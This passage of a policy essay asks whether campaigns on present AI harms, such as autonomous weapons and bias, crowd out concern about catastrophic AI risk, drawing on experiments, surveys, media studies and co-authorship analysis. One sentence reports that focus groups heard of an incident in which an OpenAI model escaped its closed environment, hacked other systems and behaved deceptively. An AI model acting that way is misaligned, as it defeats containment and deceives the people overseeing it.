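The campaign's subject matter has carried over to discussions of advanced AI more clearly than its methods have. The organisers of the Global Call list autonomous weapons among their examples of possible red lines, along with nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission. Their example would prohibit weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control and clear human accountability", two of the disarmament campaign's oldest demands. In the months after the Call's launch, they held six workshops with diplomats, researchers and others, and they report that autonomous weapons and loss of control came up at every one. Some of the people now discussing limits on advanced AI therefore treat killer robots as part of the same problem.

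The organisers do not cite the CCW talks on autonomous weapons as a model, however, although these are the longest-running attempt to agree on international limits for a use of AI. To show that countries can agree on red lines, they cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, the ozone layer and the high seas. They also cite rules that came out of work on present harms, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which opposes social scoring and mass surveillance.

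One innocent explanation is that anyone trying to prove that agreement is possible will choose treaties that exist. The organisers may also have learned what to avoid from the CCW talks in Geneva. They suggest that a group of willing countries could start negotiations, or that the General Assembly could invite them, and neither route would give any single country a veto. The weapons campaigners have reached much the same conclusion. But the organisers could equally have learned this from the landmine treaty, which they mention. They do not say that the CCW influenced them.

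A precedent would have been most valuable for verification, but nobody seems to be taking a method from the weapons talks. Responding to the leaders' statement on 28 September 2026, Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for countries to invest in technology for checking computer hardware, so that a future agreement can include both the United States and China (Brakel 2026, *Statement*). The Global Call's organisers suggest a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both ideas start from things that inspectors can find and count, such as chips or nuclear material. Drones were harder to verify because an autonomous one might differ from a human-controlled one only in its software, and the CCW has not solved that problem.

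The compromise that Russell's group discussed in 2019 also resembles a proposal for governing advanced AI. The leaders who signed the September statement want an institution that can bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such a threshold would have the weakness that Russell saw in a weight limit for drones, since developers would have a reason to stay just below it. Negotiators could learn from the 2019 discussion, but nobody appears to have drawn on it so far.

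Including killer robots in an agreement on advanced AI could also make it harder to reach. The United States and Russia have objected to binding rules on these weapons for years, and they would presumably object to the same rules in a broader treaty. The Global Call's organisers avoid this problem for now by endorsing no particular red line, and the leaders avoided it by leaving weapons out. If later negotiators also leave weapons out, the weapons campaign will have given them a reason to do so.

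### Has the deadlock used up goodwill?

If the weapons talks had used up goodwill, as Aguirre's critics feared, the clearest sign would be a government citing them as a reason to refuse another AI agreement. The American and Russian objections in November were about weapons and the laws of war, so they are not evidence of this. Whether any government has given the talks as a reason elsewhere is an open question. Answering it would require reviewing the reasons governments gave for staying out of other agreements.

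Governments have certainly lost some goodwill, but towards the CCW. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failing to adopt a mandate would weaken confidence in the forum's ability to deal with new threats. Pakistan said during the conference that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Governments that share these concerns may be less willing to accept another process that runs on consensus. That could even help with AGI if it leads them to choose a better forum, provided the United States does not refuse to join it.

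The September statement asked for a new international institution on AI, and the list of leaders who signed it is weak evidence that more than ten years of frustrating weapons talks have not discouraged governments from seeking one. The prime ministers of Norway and Ireland both signed. Norway still wanted a strong mandate to negotiate on weapons in October, and Ireland was one of the seven countries that led the push for a weapons protocol. Germany, Canada and Australia also signed.

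The same list provides little evidence for Aguirre, who would expect supporters of weapons limits to join later AI agreements more readily than other countries. The other six leaders of the push for a protocol, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, were not among the statement's first signatories. None of the five countries that voted against negotiations in October signed the statement either, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, because twenty countries picked at random from the 177 that voted or abstained would have about a 55% chance of including none of the five. A proper test would need a question on which more governments disagreed, and would have to account for some countries favouring international agreements of every kind.

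There is no weapons treaty yet, so nobody can say whether one would damage companies' goodwill towards governments. Some AI companies and their staff have defended limits of their own. According to the organisers of the Global Call, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their employers to keep the same limits. Russell had proposed a professional code along these lines in his reply to Human Rights Watch thirteen years earlier, although the staff may have reached the same view without hearing of him or the campaign.

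## Does concern about one AI harm reduce concern about another?

Campaigns can compete for the public's attention as well as for diplomats' goodwill. If people can worry about only so much at once, ten years of warnings about killer robots and biased algorithms may have left them less concerned about catastrophe. Researchers have tested for this effect in thousands of people, but nearly always in the opposite direction, by asking whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms.

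### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with the first lines of its story, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

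Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
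|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

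People who read about extinction came to see AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In the first study, they also came to see AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, but this effect was smaller in the third study and may have been due to chance.

Only the second study's fall of 0.42 favours the distraction argument. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is not a good reason to dismiss it. But the third study was larger and found a small rise. A range calculated from that study's p-value suggests that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so the study would probably have detected a large distraction effect.

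Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even when they had just read about extinction, but they rated the two about equally for impact. The similar impact ratings are strange if existential harm means everyone dying, and they suggest that many participants were not picturing it in much detail.

If campaigns on present harms reduce fear of catastrophe, people who read only about present harms should have rated existential harm lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi plotted these ratings next to those of the other groups, but their article gives no estimate of the effect. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the article evaluates only the one about distraction from present harms. They have published their data, so others could estimate the effect.

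Headlines about bias could reduce fear of catastrophe even if headlines about extinction don't reduce other fears. To believe that AI could wipe out humanity, people have to think it very powerful, and a very powerful machine can presumably also discriminate or spread lies. Reading about bias can instead make AI seem weak, because a system that can't tell two faces apart does not seem likely to take over the world. Headlines about killer robots might increase fear of catastrophe, since those robots are frightening because they are capable.

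### Worries that go together

In surveys that ask about many AI harms, people who worry about one tend to worry about the others. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns, from deepfakes and biased algorithms to "slaughterbots" and superintelligence. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single factor, roughly a person's general level of worry about AI, accounted for about half the variation in the answers.

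If everyone had the same fixed amount of worry to divide among the 16 concerns, the average correlation between them would be about −0.07, because anyone who worried more about one would worry less about the others. The survey rules that out, but each person could still have a fixed amount that differs from other people's. An anxious person may have twice as much worry to divide as a calm one, and some people tick high numbers on every questionnaire. Both differences would raise the correlations. A survey taken at one moment also can't show how someone's fear of superintelligence changes when they start to worry about deepfakes.

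Concerns about different AI harms can be correlated and still be distinct. In their own factor analysis, Hoes and Gilardi found that concerns about existential risks were separate from concerns about immediate ones. Extra information may not change either kind of concern very much. About half of Clearer Thinking's participants read a long description of each concern, with examples, while the rest read only a sentence. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the long descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

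Changes in concern over time provide a rough test of whether worrying about injustice crowds out worrying about extinction. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about bias and inequality, but politics made no clear difference to the other 14 concerns. Any crowding out should therefore occur mostly among people on the left. However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is only weak evidence against strong crowding out, because liberals may have been reacting to something else, such as a Republican administration friendly to the AI industry.

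Many people evidently have both worries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. The university's Brian O'Neill said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

### Starting with jobs and moving on to catastrophe

The answer matters to campaigners because they have to decide which harms to mention first. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried one order in focus groups where conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finished with proposals for regulation. The researchers expected that discussing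 familiar problems first would make them more credible when they raised unfamiliar ones.

This was not enough in the July round. The script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

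This evidence does cover people who heard about present harms before catastrophe, but it is thin. The script always started with present harms, so we can't tell whether starting there helped, hurt or made no difference. Engagious also made other changes between rounds, such as dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber and starting to admit that the risks sounded like science fiction. The most we can conclude is that hearing about lost jobs did not stop people from being frightened by a real incident soon afterwards.

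In the first round, participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This makes the order less important, because an advocate who wants those policies may not need to change anyone's mind about extinction.

Larger message tests rank harms by how strongly they motivate people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise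 the public, so they had a practical interest in finding a clear winner.

A forced choice of this kind can't detect crowding out, because someone who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling cannot also pick one about extinction, even if both alarm them equally.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had planned to compare harms by people's intentions and by actions such as signing a petition.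 That comparison shows which harm is most effective for recruiting people, but to learn whether concern about one harm reduces concern about another, researchers would also have to ask people who had just read about data centres' water use how much they feared extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British government's summit at Bletchley. These searches rose only in late August 2025, when there were many press stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout. A present harm seems to have made people curious about regulating AI, which could help anyone promoting a bill, but there is no sign that it made them think about extinction.

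### Newsrooms, committees and foundations

Experiments on individuals can't measure how institutions divide limited time and money among AI harms. A survey respondent can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with twelve days for hearings has to choose. If it uses one day for deepfakes, it has eleven left for everything else, even if its members are as frightened of superintelligence as before. Newsrooms and foundations face similar choices. The experiments also can't show the effects of years of campaigning, as opposed to those of five headlines.

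In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people treating AI as human, interprets her experiments similarly. They are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

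Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, also separates the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong, because he thought neither effect had appeared and the two coalitions had often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to work together.

News coverage gives some idea of how attention is divided among AI harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 that described some harm from AI. About half mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs or political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0%, existential risk in 7.2%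 and environmental damage in 1.9%. One article could count towards several categories. A language model did most of the sorting, and it put about 15% of 1,060 hand-labelled summaries in a plainly wrong category.

These proportions matter because the same number of articles makes up a larger share of the smaller subject's coverage. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of the articles and risks to society in about 8,250. If editors had replaced one in twenty of the articles on society with one on extinction, readers would hardly have noticed the loss, but coverage of extinction would have grown by about a third. So if the causes do compete for space, stories about present harms could be substantially reducing coverage of catastrophe without anyone in AI ethics noticing.

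Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of articles, so their totals can't show whether coverage of one subject rose as coverage of another fell. But they also compared outlets, and found that those on the far left and far right reported more on nearly every category of AI risk than the least partisan ones did. That would be surprising if each newsroom had the same fixed amount of space for AI's dangers and only divided it differently.

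Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found something similar in the United States, where right-leaning outlets that wrote about AI safety failures focused on extinction and loss of control. Yet according to YouGov, the outlets that wrote most about extinction were not the ones whose readers have become more afraid of it.

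### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

For most of 2023, critics and defenders of extinction talk argued about whether it distracted from present harms, without offering much evidence. Near the end of that year, an AI governance analyst who felt closer to AI safety than to AI ethics looked for evidence on the same question. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest, but it did look beyond individual opinions.

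One part of the analysis used Google searches since January 2022. People search for everything to do with AI more often when AI is in the news, so interest in extinction and interest in bias will rise together even if neither affects the other. The analyst's causal model tries to remove this common influence by comparing, in effect, times when the public was equally interested in AI as a whole but more or less interested in existential risk. If, in this comparison, people searched more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, when they also searched more for existential risk, the model counts the difference as an effect of interest in existential risk.

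In this model, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the League rose by 0.3 standard deviations. If search interest follows a bell curve, that would move the League from the 50th percentile of its usual range to about the 62nd. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount, which would move them to about the 38th percentile, although people look up copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 standard deviations. For most other topics, including autonomous weapons, the analyst could not distinguish the effect from zero.

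The analyst called this weak evidence, because the model is correct only if nothing else affects both kinds of search. If one witness at a Senate hearing talked about bias and another about extinction, people would search for both, and the model would wrongly attribute the searches about bias to interest in extinction. A worse problem for judging whether earlier campaigns helped or hindered is that the model assumes influence runs only from existential risk to the other topics. If a film about killer robots led viewers to look up existential risk, the model would record this as existential risk drawing attention to killer robots.

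AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023, and Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Narayanan each had a sudden jump. Journalists writing about extinction may have wanted a sceptic to quote, which would have given the ethics advocates publicity too.

Foundations also kept funding work on present harms that year. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this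 funding before the risk of extinction from AI became news.

Open Philanthropy was funding work on catastrophic risk over the same period. Its budget is separate from Ford's, so Ford's grants to fight bias don't reduce what Open Philanthropy can spend. Crowding out is more likely inside an organisation that funds both kinds of work, such as FLI, so the budgets of such organisations would be more informative than totals for the whole field.

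One safety advocate, writing about Hoes and Gilardi's study, warned against assuming that its result also holds in reverse. The advocate argued that someone who thinks bias is the real problem with AI will be tempted to invent a fix for it, and may draw researchers and funding away from work on keeping advanced AI under control. By contrast, a halt to AI development would also reduce many present harms. Campaigns on present harms could plausibly hinder work on catastrophic risk by drawing away talented people, who may be scarcer than money, but the advocate named nobody who had changed jobs for this reason.

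### Clean air and climate change

Environmentalism has been divided between local harms and distant, possibly catastrophic ones for longer than AI has. The 2023 analyst doubted the claim, sometimes made, that environmentalists manage this division without complaints about distraction. Campaigners who care about overfishing or habitat loss but not climate change do complain that climate takes all the attention, but there are few of them. Many more people in AI care about present harms and reject speculative ones, so we should expect more complaints there, whether or not attention has moved away from present harms.

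Air pollution is the most instructive case. It contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and much of it comes from the same emissions that warm the planet, yet climate change gets more political attention in rich countries. Santosh Harish, who works on air quality, did not think climate change had distracted from air pollution. He said that rich countries started to care about climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor air dirtier than the World Health Organization's guidelines has fallen in richer countries and stayed flat in poorer ones. This doesn't rule out a distraction, since the air might have improved faster without concern about climate change.

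In rich countries, concern about air pollution came before concern about climate change, much as concern about near-term AI harms came before concern about catastrophic risk. According to Harish, the earlier concern about air pollution did not use up people's willingness to act on climate change. But those countries had mostly dealt with their smoke by then, whereas nobody has dealt with biased algorithms or deepfakes. Poor countries are a closer match for AI because they face dirty air and a warming climate together. A useful study would compare how much they have done about climate change with how much equally poor countries with cleaner air have done.

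## Where researchers and campaigners cooperated and where they split

The two research communities held their first big meetings three weeks apart. The Montreal workshop on fairness took place in December 2014, and AI researchers began arriving in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015 for FLI's conference on the future of AI. For several years, people from both communities signed the same documents and joined the same organisation. By spring 2023, some of the best known were attacking each other in public. Most of the anger came from people in AI ethics, and it matters here if it deprived existential-risk advocates of allies.

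### Puerto Rico and the research letter

The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what anyone said. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn as speakers in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might improve itself so fast that people could not keep up. Other sessions covered jobs, human-level AI, and law and ethics. Ryan Calo gave the introductory talk on law, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also attended. In 2023 both publicly criticised talk of extinction, so at least some later critics had met its leading advocates early on.

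In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach recalls that very few people at FLI's Puerto Rico meeting came from machine ethics, which tries to build moral considerations into software, or from the branches of engineering that study accidents in complex systems. He thought the organisers either knew little about this work or did not consider it a priority. Algorithmic bias also received little or no attention there, but Wallach admits that the same was true of the first workshop he helped run, that autumn.

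FLI paid for Wallach's workshops, which were meant to fix the problem. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, held three two-day workshops of 20 to 25 people each. Wallach found that the participants knew the experts in their own field but not those working on similar problems in other fields. FLI also funded the weapons campaign. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reports a grant of $104,000 to the political scientist Heather Roff and the disarmament group Article 36 for a year's research into what meaningful human control of a weapon involves. The grant came from Musk's $10 million. In both cases, people worried about superintelligence funded work on nearer-term problems, but the benefit to their own cause is harder to see.

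The conference also led to an open letter. Over 70 experts had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, but also Oren Etzioni, who later disputed Bostrom's argument, and two pioneers of modern AI, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A Popular Science journalist had interviewed LeCun and Bengio and found that they considered fears of an AI apocalypse largely irrelevant and bad for the field. They could still sign the letter because it called only for research into making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction.

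Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) proposed short-term and long-term research on AI in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Their short-term list covered lost jobs, legal liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. They warned that inequality caused by automation might follow lines of race, class and gender, but they did not list biased decisions by algorithms. For the long term, they wanted research on keeping very capable systems under control. They argued that this work was worth a modest investment even if such systems were unlikely, much as home insurance is worth buying even though most houses never burn down.

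Nearer problems probably helped existential-risk advocates here. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still support research on driverless cars and weapons, and having their name beside Yudkowsky's made his concerns look more respectable. The disarmament campaign deserves a little of the credit, because its proposed ban gave Russell and his colleagues one of their research questions. AI ethics deserves much less, because its first workshop had taken place only a month before.

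### One organisation and one list

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives focused on AI challenges*. They wanted to develop best practices for the industry and invited non-profits to join. In May 2017 the new members included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Human Rights Watch, along with Data & Society and Upturn, two organisations that study how technology affects people's rights and opportunities. The partnership later announced another 21 members, among them FLI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute. All three movements described here therefore had organisations in the partnership. It planned working groups, fellowships for people at non-profits and a prize for papers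 on AI and society.

Joining the partnership committed members to little, and this led one of them to leave. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 after about a year, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. The members also disagreed so radically that the partnership's publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted to ban facial recognition outright. Access Now objected to the companies' conduct and the search for consensus, and did not blame the existential-risk groups.

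FLI had meanwhile held a second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, to find out whether AI researchers had any shared vision. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up a list of principles from existing reports, surveyed the participants, had small groups rewrite the list and then asked everyone to vote on each version. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) puts five of these under research, thirteen under "ethics and values" and five under "longer-term issues". The same list therefore covers personal privacy, an arms race in autonomous weapons and AI that improves itself.

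Under the 90% rule, more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle, so the list was bound to leave out whatever divided them. No principle mentions bias or discrimination, although Wallach writes that algorithmic bias became a central concern in the two years after his first workshop. A few come close, such as the requirement that a court's AI system be able to explain its decisions. People outside AI safety evidently found the principles acceptable. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Anthony Romero, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union, as a signatory.

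People who signed the principles did not always agree about priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with a principle against assuming an upper limit to what AI could do. But he was bothered by its apparent suggestion that superhuman AI might come very soon, which he called "a distraction" from larger and nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI. Bengio thought people could address both concerns, arguing that sharing the benefits of AI would also make it safer because people in violent and unequal societies are more likely to misuse it. The complaint about distraction already existed in 2017, but nobody had yet asked governments to choose between the two concerns.

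### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. These included the models' environmental costs, the prejudices in their training data and people's tendency to assume that a fluent machine understands what it writes. Google said Gebru had resigned, while she said Google had fired her. Thousands of Google employees, academics and others signed a letter supporting her.

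Some people later blamed the existential-risk community for not speaking up for Gebru. In an online discussion among effective altruists after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, one participant recalled almost no support for her from people worried about extinction, and could not find any prominent effective altruist on a list of her supporters. The participant thought this had probably contributed to her hostility towards the movement. Another agreed that speaking up would have been a very easy way to show solidarity. A third doubted that kind words alone would have changed much, and said that anyone who wanted effective altruists to spend money on present harms would have to show that the money did more good there than elsewhere.

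The evidence for the silence is one reader's search of one list. Most AI researchers did not sign such lists either, so a fair test would compare AI safety researchers with other researchers of similar seniority and count people who supported Gebru in other ways. It would also have to account for the fact that some of the most prominent safety researchers worked for Google or DeepMind and may have feared for their own jobs. Even if safety researchers were unusually quiet, nobody can say how much difference it made, and Gebru would have objected to AGI and the ideas behind it anyway.

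Still, people worried about catastrophe may have missed an opportunity. Google had parted with Gebru after she refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of its technology. Anyone who hoped that staff would one day warn the public about a much more dangerous system had their own reasons to object. If they had objected, Gebru's supporters might have listened to them more patiently in 2023.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

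FLI published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who included Musk, Russell and Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They also raised present harms, asking whether machines should flood the internet with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, before asking about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. They cited *Stochastic Parrots* in the first footnote.

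On 31 March Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter in a reply published through Gebru's institute, DAIR. They accused the signatories of exaggerating what AI could do and of ignoring harm that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and large-scale data theft. They thought calling AI a "powerful digital mind" hid the responsibility of the people who built and sold it. But they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed similar measures themselves. They also wanted laws that would force companies to disclose what they were doing.

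The two groups were therefore closer on policy than the tone of the reply suggests, but they disagreed about what the danger was and who was causing it. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as a sign that AI ethics and AI safety share a critique of uncontrolled AI development. That may be true of many signatories, but some of the most influential people in AI ethics thought the letter contributed to the problem.

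Some people outside AI ethics also refused to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter also lost some support because people in AI safety disagreed about how much to ask for. Yudkowsky, for example, did not sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little to prevent extinction.

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its May statement on extinction, which proposed no law, pause or institution. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and in it the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among AI's immediate risks. None of this was in the statement itself, which is the part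 most people read.

The Center for AI Safety wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to be short so that people who found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks could do so. This brought in signatories from well outside AI safety, including Marian Croak, who ran Google's responsible-AI centre; Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner; and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Critics such as Calo and Bender dismissed the statement as a distraction.

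The letters LeCun and Bengio signed in 2015 did little to predict their later views on extinction risk. Both signed the research letter while dismissing fears of an apocalypse, and both signed the letter against autonomous weapons that July. Eight years later, Bengio signed the extinction statement. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose leaders did not sign. Both men had supported the same earlier campaigns, so those cannot explain why only Bengio changed his mind. The sudden improvement in chatbots is a likelier reason, although LeCun saw the same chatbots and drew a different conclusion.

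FLI still sought cooperation after the quarrel. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms. Groups from the two sides have also campaigned together for particular laws since 2024.

### Who writes papers with whom

Open letters attract famous people with strong opinions, who may not resemble the researchers they seem to speak for. Roytburg and Miller looked at a much larger group, starting with 102,329 papers from conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that were not about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

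They labelled authors in the same way. Authors whose papers had matched only safety keywords were "pure safety", those whose papers had matched only ethics keywords were "pure ethics", and everyone else was "mixed". Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed, so a majority had used the vocabulary of both fields.

This is hard to reconcile with the study's main finding. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% of collaborations that stayed inside one camp as links between authors "exclusively focused" on safety or on ethics. But by their own definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because the paper's keywords would count towards both authors' labels. If the calculation had covered only pure authors, the figure would have been 100%, so it must have put mixed authors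 in one camp or the other.

The other percentages in the study support this reading. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. If every author belongs to one of the two camps, then for every 100 pairs of co-authors from different camps there were about 277 pairs of safety researchers and 214 pairs of ethics researchers. That puts 491 of 591 pairs, or 83.1%, within a camp.

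So the figure seems to mean that most co-authors work mainly on the same subject. Someone with nine papers on safety and one on fairness would presumably count as a safety researcher, and a paper written with a similar colleague would count as a collaboration within the safety camp. The figure still indicates a strong preference, since only about half of collaborations would be within a camp if the two camps were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random. But many researchers could still be moving between the subjects, so the figure does not show that the two communities are isolated.

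The 51% may overstate how many people work on both. A single keyword from the other list was enough to classify an author as mixed, and some keywords were very general. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", for example, and the ethics list included "transparency" and "copyright". A paper about killer robots could easily have matched both, because "meaningful human control" was an ethics keyword and "AI weaponization" a safety one. Authors with many papers also had more chances to be classified as mixed. Someone would have to read a sample of the mixed authors' papers to find out how many contribute to both fields.

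Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher they could connect. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the chain from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. In their summary, they attribute this to 5% of papers, but they measured authors. The result is also weaker evidence about the divide than it seems, because when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people connect most scientific networks, and the divide between safety and ethics added less than two percentage points.

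The lengths of the chains are more informative. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0%, against 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of someone in safety than of someone else in ethics. This may be because AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and social science as well as computing. Within seven steps, pairs from different camps were about as likely to reach each other as pairs from the same camp.

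### Four ways of treating the other field

Co-authorship does not show whether researchers are hostile to another field or just ignore it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could examine this further because they used a language model to grade the papers' content. The model gave separate scores from 1 to 4 for engagement with the other field and for integration of the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or more counted as high, so there were four possible combinations of high and low scores.

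| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

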